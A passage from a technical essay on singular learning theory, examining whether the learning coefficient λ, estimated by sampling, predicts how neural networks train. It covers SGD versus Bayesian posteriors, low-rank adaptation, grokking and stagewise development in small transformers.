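| 500 | 468,750 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 |

The last value is the true limit for the power-law matrix, because none of its singular values is zero. Every full-rank matrix has the same λ, so we can't infer from λ how quickly the singular values fall.

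The argument is sound up to this point. Without a gap, the theorem guarantees nothing at intermediate precision. The approximation could still work without that guarantee, but Vaintrob claims that it doesn't. He says that the small values can't be treated as zero, that the large values aren't separated enough, and that the predicted growth of the free energy doesn't even follow the right power law. He doesn't derive these claims and says that he is leaving out a lot of mathematics.

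A numerical check should be feasible. The singular theory gives a coefficient between 375,000 and 500,000 for any rank. If the measured coefficient were 100,000 at some precision, no choice of rank could reproduce it, and Vaintrob would be right about that precision. If it stayed within the range, choosing the wrong rank would cause an error of at most a third. The same test on much smaller matrices would take little compute.

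Vaintrob also notes that the example could mislead. The singular values that don't follow the power law may matter more than those that do, or matrix factorisation may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in a full network.

### Exact coefficients for low-rank adaptation

Vaintrob calls the factorisation example "LoRA", after low-rank adaptation, but engineers use this name for a somewhat different method. They freeze a pretrained weight matrix and add to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, so they factorise an update rather than the whole matrix. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) derive exact results for this method in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*.

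When the network is approximated as linear in the update, whether the data can reveal a given update depends on the activations that enter the layer and the gradients that show how the network's output responds to that layer. If the data can reveal every relevant low-rank update, the learning coefficient is the same as for a linear network with one hidden layer.

For example, a rank-8 adapter that modifies a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable weights. When the correct update has rank 8, the formula gives λ = 32,736, almost half the number of weights. When the correct update is exactly zero, it gives λ = 16,376, almost a quarter.

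When some low-rank updates have no observable effect in the data, the learning coefficient can differ from the formula's value. The lowest local coefficient may then belong to a solution whose rank differs from that of the true update, and measuring only near the true update would miss that solution.

These results show that the singular theory can give exact answers for a widely used method, but they don't answer Vaintrob's objection, because they depend on exact zeros, either in the correct update or in the network's response. Suppose a pretrained network is nearly perfect for its new task, so that the correct update has eight singular values of 0.001. In the limit its λ is 32,736, even though at low precision it may behave much more like a network that needs no update. Ferry and colleagues found experimentally that the response varies strongly between layers. We would still have to measure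 whether a particular layer has a clear gap between detectable and undetectable updates.

Ferry and colleagues also had to correct for finite sample sizes. A common way to estimate λ is to sample at several temperatures and fit a straight line to the average loss against 1/β, since the asymptotic theory gives a slope of λ/n. At finite n the relationship can curve, especially for deep networks, so the estimate depends on the temperatures chosen. Ferry and colleagues therefore fit a quadratic instead.

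In the ten-direction example, where λ is 5, fitting a straight line through the average losses at nβ = 10⁴ and nβ = 10⁶ gives an estimate of only 2.24, because the loss at the higher temperature (nβ = 10⁴) largely determines the slope. A quadratic fit can correct for slight curvature, but no fit can recover the contribution of directions that are unresolved at every sampled temperature.

### Keeping the measurements without the limit

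Vaintrob appears to have been more optimistic in 2023, when he thought realistic sample sizes were large enough for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. This can be true when the relevant scales are far apart. If the small linear network has to learn a map with singular values of 1, 0.001 and 0.001, its coefficient should be close to the rank-one value of 18 when the precision is well above 1 and well below a million. In that range, an exact theory of the idealised rank-one map would be more useful than the true limit of 25.5.

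In his 2025 post, Vaintrob doesn't rule this out. He still hopes that singularities in some smaller set of variables, other than the weights, will explain how networks learn. He objects that researchers treat their measurements as confirmation of the singular theory when the measurements would make sense without it.

Vaintrob would describe them in thermodynamic terms instead. LaMont and Wiggins (2017) had already developed the comparison in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treating sample size as inverse temperature. They defined the learning capacity as the counterpart of heat capacity, the energy needed to warm an object by one degree. This definition requires neither a singularity nor an infinite dataset. Vaintrob puts the 2023 modular addition estimates in this thermodynamic category, along with recent work on susceptibilities.

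Under this reinterpretation, the tethered coefficient is still the slope of the complexity term, whether or not the loss has a singularity. So one can measure it at many precisions, starting from a very low one, and add up the slopes to get the complexity term.

The reinterpretation gives up the guarantees that hold in the limit, including independence from coordinates and the simple formula λ/n for the expected error on new data. Calling the coefficient a heat capacity makes it easier to remember that they are missing.

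### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would measure one trained network at many values of nβ, spanning several powers of ten, with the tether held fixed. The competing accounts lead to different patterns:

| Account | Coefficient as nβ rises tenfold |
|---|---|
| Singularity with a clear gap | Stays nearly constant, at the theoretical value |
| Evenly spaced log-eigenvalues | Rises by a fixed amount |
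| Power-law eigenvalues | Rises by a fixed factor |
| Fixed cost per neuron, as in the averaging example | Falls from a high peak towards λ |

Changing the width would help identify the last case. In the averaging example, doubling the number of neurons doubles the height of the peak but leaves λ at 1/2.

Vaintrob states that estimates for realistic networks don't level off as the asymptotic theory predicts, but his post includes no measurements of this. The closest existing measurement is from Ji and colleagues, who found a steady rise for parts of Pythia-1B. This favours Vaintrob's claim, but they used a behavioural loss, so their result doesn't show how the training loss behaves. Tests on deep linear networks do agree with the theory, but researchers built them around exact singularities.

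Sampling at such high precision takes a lot of computation. With a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 100 and γ = 1, a chain needs about 25 million steps at nβ = 10⁶. Small modular addition networks are a sensible place to start because they are small, their idealised coefficients are known, and researchers can vary the prime, the width and the precision separately. If a coefficient stayed near its theoretical value over several powers of ten, at several widths, that would show that approximate singularities are enough for that task. If it kept changing with precision or grew in proportion to the width, those networks would not have reached the regime that the singular theory describes.

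## Does gradient-based training behave enough like Bayesian sampling?

Vaintrob's objections apply even to a network that learns exactly as a Bayesian would. A second objection is that low free energy makes a solution likely under the posterior but doesn't ensure that gradient descent will reach it. Gradient descent may follow a path that leads elsewhere, or may need far longer than the training run to get there. The free energy formula would then predict the wrong network, even if it is accurate at realistic sample sizes.

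### How gradient noise differs from Langevin noise

SGLD, the sampler behind most estimates of λ, adds noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point. The *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning, explain that when noise is uniform in this way and the only force is down the gradient of a potential, the flows of probability between any two neighbouring points can cancel exactly, a condition physicists call detailed balance. The process then settles into a density that falls exponentially with the potential, which is the form of the posterior.

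The noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) comes from the choice of examples in each batch. It is strong in directions where the gradient varies a lot between examples, and it changes as the weights move. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that training with such noise need not have an equilibrium of this exponential form.

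Linear regression shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the labels carry random errors with variance 1. Near the minimum, the gradient noise along a direction of curvature h then has variance h/B, where B is the batch size. For small steps with learning rate η, the weight's variance settles at η/(2B). The curvature cancels, because stiff directions get both a stronger pull and stronger noise. With η = 0.1 and B = 100, SGD compares with a posterior at nβ = 2,000 and γ = 1 as follows:

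| Curvature h | Standard deviation under SGD, once settled | Standard deviation under the posterior | Steps SGD needs to settle, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 10 |
| 10⁻² | 0.022 | 0.218 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.022 | 0.913 | 100,000 |

SGD and Bayesian sampling agree in the stiff direction only because I chose nβ to match them there. No single value of nβ fits the other rows. SGD behaves as if the sampling precision were 2,000 along the first direction and 20 million along the last.

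For the ten directions with curvatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁹, the average excess loss multiplied by 2,000 is 1.90 for the posterior and 0.56 for SGD. The SGD figure is half the sum of the curvatures, so the loss fluctuations in such a run measure sharpness and contain almost no information about how many directions are curved.

With squared error, SGD's noise can vanish. Each example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on that example, so once the network fits every example exactly, the gradient is zero on every batch and SGD stops moving. A Langevin sampler would keep moving among the minima.

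Noise can also keep the weights circulating. Suppose the loss has different curvatures in two directions, and the noise kicks the weights along both at once. Each kick moves the weights diagonally, but they return faster along the direction with higher curvature, so they come back by a different path and always circulate the same way around. The distribution of the weights may stop changing, but detailed balance fails. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calls this a nonequilibrium steady state. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show that the weights have reached equilibrium.

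Step size also matters. The regression example treats training as continuous, but if the noise has fixed strength, discrete steps increase the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), which is 20 when ηh = 1.9 and infinite when ηh = 2. According to *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026), networks trained by gradient descent typically operate close to this limit, which is absent from the usual continuous models of SGD.

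Schmid and Murray derive equations for the mean and covariance of the weights, in which the mean descends the loss plus a penalty that grows with both curvature and covariance. This penalty pushes training away from sharp regions. The equations predicted the average path of small networks better than noiseless gradient flow did, but failed when the distribution of the weights was far from Gaussian. The posterior near a singular minimum is usually far from Gaussian too.

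### What Skalse and Murfet conceded

In 2023 Joar Skalse, a critic of singular learning theory, and Daniel Murfet, one of its main proponents, debated what the theory explains. Although Skalse was the critic, he did not think the Bayesian assumption was a serious problem, because experiments suggested that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet thought the gap between the two methods was probably wider than Skalse believed.

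Skalse objected that λ measures complexity relative to a model's parameterisation, so a function with a low λ need not be simple. His example was a polynomial model with a single data point, (1, 1). The coefficient of x⁴ is one weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Skalse argued that the function x⁴ has a lower λ than the constant function 1, even though the constant function is intuitively simpler.

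The example doesn't quite work. With a single data point, every solution has λ = 1/2, because the loss always rises quadratically with the first weight. With enough data to determine the whole polynomial, λ is 5/2 for both functions, and they differ only in multiplicity (11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant). Skalse's general point is still right, because the example works after a small change. If the products become powers of single weights, giving coefficients a, b², c³, d⁴ and e⁵, λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant.

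Murfet largely accepted that point. He distinguished the question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thought the theory came close to answering the first but was far from answering the second, and he agreed that some popular accounts had let readers believe otherwise. Skalse accepted that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, and thought the theory might help explain sudden changes during training.

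Murfet listed gaps even in the answer to the first question. It was unclear whether the limit of infinite data is appropriate in practice. Nobody had established how the posterior's generalisation error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD. Some of the theorem's technical conditions, such as the bound on how much the log-likelihood varies, might not hold in the cases that matter.

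Vaintrob argued more directly against treating SGD as a Bayesian sampler. Networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the sums when they could learn the general rule, and he saw no way to explain this without sharply distinguishing SGD from Bayesian sampling. Skalse replied that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian sampler would occasionally find it too.

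If two solutions fit equally well and their λ values differ by only 10, the leading term of the free energy formula gives odds of 10⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of the solution with lower λ at n = 10,000. For memorisation to occur even occasionally, the neglected constants would have to cancel nearly all of that advantage. The frequency of each outcome over many runs therefore tests whether training behaves enough like Bayesian sampling, but neither side had those frequencies.

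In the 2024 AXRP interview, Murfet said that inferring changes during training from changes in the posterior was still not rigorous. It was the kind of prediction one might make by assuming the two processes are similar, and then check.

### Transitions in the polygon network

The polygon network allows such a check because Chen and colleagues classified many of its critical points, the weight settings where the gradient is zero. None of their training runs switched from pentagon to hexagon, although the posterior does.

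To see as many transitions as possible, Chen and colleagues started one set of runs close to four-sided solutions, which have high loss, and trained for 4,500 passes through the data. They started another 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100. In both sets, training paused at the critical points they had classified. Transitions were uncommon. In an appendix covering 30 random seeds from the first set, only seven runs made a transition.

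Across the experiments there were eight distinct transitions. Six were between variants of the square, one led from a square to the pentagon, and one led from the pentagon to a variant of itself. The loss fell and the estimated λ rose each time. (For the most degenerate squares the estimates were negative, so only their order means anything.)

Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", a sample size at which the posterior switches from favoring one of the same two solutions to favoring the other. They found evidence of an antecedent for six of the eight transitions. For the other two, it would occur at such a small sample size that whether it exists depends on poorly known constants.

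This support is weaker than it sounds because, if we ignore the constants, two solutions always have a crossover when one has lower loss and the other has lower λ. So the hypothesis mostly restates the observation that λ rose as the loss fell. It doesn't require the crossover to be near the number of samples used in training, or the new solution to have the highest posterior probability.

Neither was true of the transition from the pentagon to its variant. In the variant, the unused input's arrow has zero length and its bias is 1/12, the input's average value, so the network always outputs that average for it. The variant's loss is 0.06180, about 10% below the pentagon's, and its λ is 8.5, which is 1.5 above the pentagon's. With the prior's constants included, the two free energies cross at about n = 1,594.

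Training made this move with 1,000 samples. At that size, the formula gives odds of about 31 to 1 for the pentagon over the variant and about 50,000 to 1 for the hexagon over the variant. The variant is never the most probable solution at any sample size, because the pentagon is more probable than the variant below 1,594 samples and the hexagon is more probable than the variant above about 200. Gradient descent took the step because the step lowered the loss, and the algorithm does not penalise the extra 1.5 in λ.

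SGD's failure to reach the hexagon may be due to the pentagon's three free weights having zero gradient on every example, which means that batch noise doesn't move them either. A Langevin sampler would move randomly along these directions and might eventually reach the hexagon, but SGD doesn't move along them at all. In runs that left the pentagon for its variant, the unused input's weights were presumably outside the range where they are free.

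The posterior at n = 700 is calculated from scratch over all the weights, without using the posterior at n = 600, so a posterior transition from one polygon to the other doesn't involve moving along a path between them.

### The same order on different clocks

Levine suggests looking for an exact link between training and the posterior in deep linear networks, where both are easier to analyse. Starting from small weights suitably aligned with the data, such a network learns the singular values of the target map one at a time, largest first. As n grows, the posterior also includes large singular values first, because they reduce the loss most.

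Gradient-based training and the Bayesian posterior delay small singular values by different amounts. In a two-layer network whose learned values all start at 10⁻⁶, a singular value of 0.1 takes about eight times as long to reach half its target as a singular value of 1. With n samples, the posterior favors including a singular value s once ns²/2 exceeds its complexity penalty, which grows as log n. If both values add the same amount to λ, the smaller one needs more than 100 times as many samples. The delays in training also depend on the starting weights, which have no effect on the posterior.

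So training time isn't a simple substitute for sample size, even where the order is identical. The network also stays near a saddle point between learning one singular value and the next. The loss decreases in some directions there, so the local learning coefficient is undefined. Levine lists finding the right replacement as part of the open problem.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

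*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) makes the strongest claim for a correspondence between SGD and Bayesian sampling. It models late-stage SGD as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss weights. In this model, SGD settles locally into the posterior at a different temperature.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker model how far a network's weights travel from their starting point during training. In ordinary diffusion, this distance grows as the square root of time. In neural networks, it often grows faster than that early in training and slower later. They propose that late in training the distance grows as t^(d_s/(2λ)), where λ is the local learning coefficient and d_s, the "spectral dimension", describes how quickly the volume of weights that training has reached grows with time.

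They use these quantities to calculate a single diffusion coefficient D for each region where λ is roughly constant. The steady state there has density proportional to exp(−gL/D), where g is the strength of the gradient's pull. Apart from the prior, this is the posterior with g/D in place of nβ.

The power law fitted language models, image models and many small digit classifiers well. For a language model with about a million weights, the exponent was 0.33. For three image classifiers it was 0.004 or less, so training ten times longer would increase the distance by at most about 1%.

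The good fit confirms slow diffusion but provides little information about λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ rather than measuring it separately, so any value of λ would have fitted equally well. This also weakens their test of the prediction that d_s never exceeds λ, because d_s calculated this way satisfies the prediction whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever λ is.

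A second experiment directly compared the distribution of SGD solutions with the posterior. The researchers trained many identical small networks with SGD on a synthetic two-class dataset, sampled the posterior with SGLD, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD solutions fell into one cluster more often than posterior samples did. After the researchers adjusted the SGD distribution for temperature, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

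This is better evidence, but the adjustment has a free parameter, a length scale ξ, which the paper chose by checking how well the theoretical SGD distribution matched the observed one. The chosen value, 0.5, also conflicts with the paper's interpretation of its formula, D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), as giving faster diffusion where λ is small. That interpretation holds only when ξ is greater than 1. At ξ = 0.5, the formula gives slower diffusion where λ is small.

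The theory also assumes most of what is in dispute. It assumes batches large enough that gradient noise doesn't dominate, and it replaces noise that varies by direction with a single number. It doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Most importantly, it assumes that an approximate steady state exists. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that noise might instead sustain a flow without equilibrium. They also leave open how long SGD takes to equilibrate, which is what we most need to know for a process that stops early.

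### Larsson's drift towards lower λ

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, provides a way to estimate such a time. He considers Langevin motion that starts at a minimum of a loss V, shifted so that its minimum value is zero:

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

Here B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, and Larsson's β corresponds to nβ. When β is very large, the weights can't leave the set of minima but can move along it, and Larsson asks where they go.

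He sorts the minima into layers by their local learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m. A layer is more singular if it has a lower λ, or the same λ and a higher m. He proves that as β grows, the rescaled Dirichlet form of the process converges to a separate form on each layer. The Dirichlet form is an average of squared slopes that determines how a random process of this kind moves.

The motion this describes stays in its layer until it leaves the region under study or reaches a more singular layer. If it reaches a more singular layer, it continues there and doesn't go back. This suggests that the weights move to the most singular minima they can reach along a continuous path of minima.

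Larsson's example is the loss

V = x₁^(2k₁) · x₂^(2k₂)

which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/(2k₂) on the x₁-axis and 1/(2k₁) on the x₂-axis. If k₁ is greater than k₂, the x₂-axis is more singular. Suppose the weights start on the x₁-axis, at distance x₀ from the origin.

The coordinate x₂ fluctuates quickly around zero, and x₁ moves slowly. For any fixed x₁, the fluctuations make the average of βV equal to 1/(2k₂). The pull on x₁ is −β ∂V/∂x₁, which equals −2k₁βV/x₁. Replacing βV by its average gives

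dx₁ = −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dB₁

The loss is zero all along the x₁-axis, but the valley of low loss around it widens as x₁ shrinks, and random motion tends to carry the weights towards the wider part. The weights therefore drift towards the origin, where they reach the x₂-axis and stay on it.

Larsson doesn't give the average time this takes, but it follows from his equation. The average of x₁² changes at a rate of 2 − 2k₁/k₂, a constant, so the mean time to reach zero is

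x₀² / (2(k₁/k₂ − 1))

For x₀ = 1, k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, the mean arrival time is 0.5, and λ drops from 1/2 to 1/4 on arrival. Larsson's scaling sets β to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and a time t then corresponds to t/η² training steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the mean arrival time is 500,000 steps.

Arrival times vary widely between runs. Their exact distribution has a median of about 211,000 steps, and one run in ten takes more than 850,000. If k₁ = k₂, the two axes tie, and the most singular point is the crossing, where λ is unchanged but m rises from 1 to 2. The weights are certain to reach the crossing, with a median time of about 361,000 steps, but very long runs are common enough to make the mean time infinite.

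Half a million steps is feasible for many training runs, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the mean is only 5,000. But these figures assume gradient noise with a standard deviation of √2 in every weight. The mean time is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, it would be 100 million steps.

The drift is also slow compared with ordinary learning. At learning rate η, learning a direction of curvature h takes about 1/(ηh) steps, while the drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps needed to learn the direction, but quadruples the number needed for the drift.

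### How far Larsson's result applies to training

Larsson states the limits of the result. It requires noise of equal strength in every direction, so it covers SGLD but not ordinary SGD. It also requires an analytic loss, which excludes many ReLU networks, and weights that start at a minimum. Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to the limiting motion, and joining the motions on different layers into a single process remains open. The minima are those of the training loss on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's λ is defined for the population loss.

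The condition on the noise matters most when a network fits its training data perfectly. With squared error, batch noise then vanishes at every minimum, and so does the drift. With noisy labels, some noise remains, but it is not uniform.

Analyticity also matters. Skalse used the non-analytic loss min(|x|, |y|) to argue that a crossing of two valleys need not attract the posterior. This loss is zero on both axes, like u²v², but each valley keeps the same width until it meets the other. Repeating Larsson's averaging for this loss gives no drift.

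There is better evidence that SGD prefers flat minima. Larsson describes a proof of this by Li and colleagues (2022) for minima that form a smooth surface with positive curvature in every direction leading off it. But λ is the same everywhere on such a surface, equal to half the number of those directions. Experiments that find a preference for flat minima therefore don't establish a preference for lower λ.

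The drift also needs a connected route. Huang and Deng report a theorem by Nguyen that sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear units have a single connected set of global minima. Besides connectedness, Larsson's argument needs an analytic loss, which these networks generally don't have. The theorem also doesn't give the length of the route.

### What would make λ predictive of a run that stops early

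A trained network can have a low λ without that being why training found it. Measuring λ near one solution only requires a sampler to settle in that neighbourhood, with whatever noise researchers choose, but predicting which of two solutions training will reach requires training itself to move between them. Murfet told AXRP that the link to SGD may be especially hard to make when the solutions are far apart in weight space.

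Training doesn't have to equilibrate in every direction for the free energy to predict how often runs end in each of two solutions. Directions that stay frozen don't affect the comparison if they add the same amount to the free energy of both solutions. If runs are many times longer than the time needed to cross between the solutions, and crossings happen both ways, the proportion of runs that end in each solution should approach the odds given by the free energy. If crossings take longer than the run, the starting weights and the early path decide the outcome.

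The coefficient also has to match the precision of training. In Larsson's scaling, a learning rate of 0.001 corresponds to nβ = 1,000, so noise obscures loss differences much smaller than 0.001. The drift would respond to a valley that is nearly singular at that precision. A perturbation too small to resolve wouldn't stop the drift, even if it changed the asymptotic λ, so the relevant coefficient is one measured at nβ near 1,000. For ordinary SGD there may be no single such value, as in the regression example.

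Testing this on the polygon network would take little compute. At n = 1,000 the formula strongly favours the hexagon over the pentagon. One could start half the runs at each polygon, train them for increasing lengths of time, and count how many end at each polygon. If the two groups' counts never converge, SGD does not equilibrate between the polygons on any useful timescale. Repeating the runs with added Langevin noise would show whether the lack of that noise keeps the groups apart.

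λ might still predict the order of learning in a process that never equilibrates. In deep linear networks, strong patterns come first under both training and the posterior, because both depend on how much each pattern reduces the loss. A prediction based on that shared cause should fail when the two come apart, for example when a solution with low free energy lies behind a barrier and a worse one lies directly downhill.

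## Do estimated coefficients track what networks learn during training?

In several small networks, the estimated coefficient changed at about the time the network learned something new, and some of these changes were hard to see in the loss curve. An estimate can help detect such changes even if it isn't close to λ and training doesn't resemble Bayesian sampling. But simpler measures sometimes changed at the same time, and researchers have mostly waited until after training to match changes in the estimate to what the network learned.

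### Changes that the loss curve hides

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Units called attention heads let each position in the input draw on earlier positions. One network had 3.4 million weights and learned to predict text over 50,000 steps. The other had 51,717 weights and learned a regression task over 500,000 steps, predicting y for each new x from a short series of examples (x, y) that followed an unknown linear rule.

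They estimated the coefficient at 190 checkpoints of the regression network and analysed the language model mostly at every hundredth step. After smoothing each curve of estimates, they started a new stage wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure:

| Network | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
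| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts using position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads start attending to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
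| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights near the output shrink to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | None |

(An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same continuation will follow again.)

The loss curve clearly shows the regression network's first two boundaries but not the language model's, so the estimates revealed something that the loss did not. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared with all five random seeds.

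Because the stages cover all of training, every change falls within at least one of them, so only a change that starts or ends at a boundary is evidence that the boundary is meaningful. The best example is the language model's boundary at step 900. Around then, its predictions were closest to the frequencies of token pairs, and removing its information about position began to increase the loss. The evidence for the boundary at step 8,500 is less clear, because induction heads formed after it but previous-token heads developed both before and after it.

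Some changes in behaviour did not coincide with a stage boundary. At about step 23,000, in the middle of a stage, the regression network stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence but kept improving on the earlier ones. A one-layer language model changed its behaviour at step 900, as the two-layer model did, but in the one-layer model this was the second boundary. The first came at about step 400, after which the estimate fell for 500 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why. The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve level.

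In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the main transitions were obvious without the coefficient. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and at a random position in the others. Typical runs went through three strategies, and the researchers estimated the coefficient at six checkpoints within each, in 25 runs:

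| Strategy | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the regret could be calculated exactly and each strategy classified automatically. Regret dropped sharply at each transition while the estimated learning coefficient rose. The estimate therefore tracked the agent's learning closely, but the same transitions were visible in the regret.

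The first strategy is probably not a minimum of the regret. On the top row, half of the mouse's moves are into the wall, so a small shift towards moving left would lower the regret. The estimate of 28.4 may therefore partly reflect the slope of the regret, and reading it as "28.4 effective half-dimensions" would be too literal.

Within the third strategy, the estimate drifted down in every run while the policy and regret hardly changed. The paper attributes this decline to the network finding a simpler representation of the same policy, but the regret could also have become flatter around the same kind of representation.

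### Estimates that fall as the network improves

Singular learning theory usually describes learning as a tradeoff in which λ rises as loss falls. The mouse followed this pattern at both transitions, but other networks' estimates of λ fell as they learned. The language model's estimate fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while it was building the previous-token heads. The regression network's estimate fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while its predictions on typical inputs kept improving.

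Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall in the regression network. Many of these weights rescale the activity passing between layers. If one of them is zero, the weights it multiplies no longer affect the output, and the effective dimension drops. In the asymptotic theory, this drop occurs only if the weight is exactly zero. One component of the network's input layer also shrank, but it still carried 2.9% of the variance there, compared with about 24% for each of the main components. λ would still fully count the directions that depend on this component, so the finite-precision coefficient explains the fall more naturally than λ does.

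The fall in λ is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training follows the posterior. If both the loss and λ fall, the later solution has lower free energy at every sample size, ignoring constant terms, so we would not expect a Bayesian learner to settle on the earlier solution first. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for solutions with equal loss, and suggest that differences between gradient-based training and Bayesian inference may explain it.

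Grokking raises the same difficulty. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (March 2026) studied addition modulo a prime p in two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. The main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. In the standard set-up, the networks trained on 40% of the possible sums for 100,000 passes through the data, with a checkpoint every 100 passes.

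The networks soon fitted the training sums almost perfectly but did badly on held-out sums for a long time. During this period the estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak. It then fell while held-out accuracy rose sharply and training accuracy stayed the same. The estimate, computed from the training sums alone, therefore reflected a change that training accuracy could not show. Held-out accuracy shows the change more directly and takes much less computation to measure when such data are available.

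The paper interprets this as a move from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising one with low λ. It also derives exact coefficients, but these do not support the interpretation. For a generalising solution with K hidden units, the formula is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and one direction in these weights has no effect on the output because shrinking the outgoing weights can offset growth in the incoming ones. With p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the learning coefficient λ is 80,896, while half the number of weights is 81,408. The formula removes only that one direction per hidden unit, so λ reflects the architecture and almost nothing about the solution.

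The paper's formulas put λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for a memorising solution, which is lower than for the generalising one. The explanation requires the generalising solution to have the lower λ. However, the values for the two solutions are not really comparable, because the memorising formula keeps the first layer fixed and counts only the outgoing weights. The paper notes that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct hidden units, but it would have to use no more than about a third of its hidden units to bring the generalising value below 27,100.

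The generalising formula also can't describe the loss that the researchers sampled, because the formula counts 161,792 independent directions. The 1,123 training sums have 53 outputs each, or about 59,500 in total, so at most that many independent directions can change the training outputs to first order. Even the full table of 2,809 sums has only 148,877 outputs.

The final estimates rose linearly with p and with the number of hidden units, as the formula predicts. The researchers treat the absolute values as dependent on the sampler and test only this scaling. But if each hidden unit contributed a roughly fixed amount, the estimates would also rise linearly with width, whether or not the solution is singular. The modular addition estimates from 2023 rose much less with width, so the scaling may not carry over to other networks that learn the same task.

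Networks trained with larger learning rates had lower peaks in the estimate and spent less time memorising before they generalised. The paper suggests that larger steps keep training away from solutions with high λ, but calls this an interpretation. Some of the shorter delay must have a simpler cause, because the paper measured the delay in passes through the data, and a larger learning rate covers more training time T in each pass.

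### Would a simpler measure have shown the same?

The most common alternative to the estimated coefficient is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. In the grokking experiment, the trace and the coefficient rose together, peaked before the networks generalised, and then fell together. Either measure would have shown the transition, and the trace does not need a sampler. They diverged only after accuracy levelled off, when the coefficient kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise.

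The coefficient did better in the regression transformer. Hoogland and colleagues report that the trace and the largest eigenvalue missed three of the network's four stage boundaries, but they had used the coefficient to define those boundaries. Curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, which counted against it because this was in the middle of a stage. Yet the network's use of later examples stopped improving at about step 23,000, so the fall in curvature may have marked a real change that the coefficient missed.

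The trace and the coefficient can move in opposite directions even on an ordinary quadratic loss. Suppose a network has one direction of curvature 100 and a hundred directions of curvature 1, and that the tether's cutoff is also 1, about the value for the regression transformer. Later, the steep direction doubles in curvature and the others halve:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 200 |
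| Trace | 200 | 250 |
| Tethered coefficient | 25.5 | 17.2 |

The trace rises by a quarter because the steep direction dominates it. The estimated coefficient falls by a third because each direction can contribute at most 1/2, and the hundred weaker directions make up nearly all of it. All 101 directions remain curved, so λ is 50.5 both times.

A disagreement between the coefficient and the trace is therefore good evidence that the coefficient responds to many moderate curvatures that barely affect the trace, but it is not evidence of a singularity. This sensitivity can be a practical advantage. A fairer comparison would put the eigenvalues into the tethered formula, as Ji and colleagues did for parts of Pythia-1B. If the result matched the sampled curve, curvature alone would explain the curve. Any difference would come from higher-order terms in the loss, slopes or incomplete sampling.

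Hoogland and colleagues plot an even simpler measure, the size of the weights, beside the coefficient but don't assess whether it would have produced the same stages. Weight size matters particularly for grokking, because earlier research linked it to the delay in generalising, and the quadratic networks were trained with a small penalty on large weights. Shrinking the weights changes how strongly the output responds to a perturbation, which could also lower the estimate.

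The reinforcement learning results also have a simple explanation. A policy that ignores where the cheese is can stay intact under many changes to the network. A policy that has to choose the right direction in every state can go wrong in many more ways, so random perturbations should raise its regret more. Sensitivity to perturbation is a sensible notion of complexity that doesn't require a limit or a posterior.

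### When a general solution gives way to memorisation

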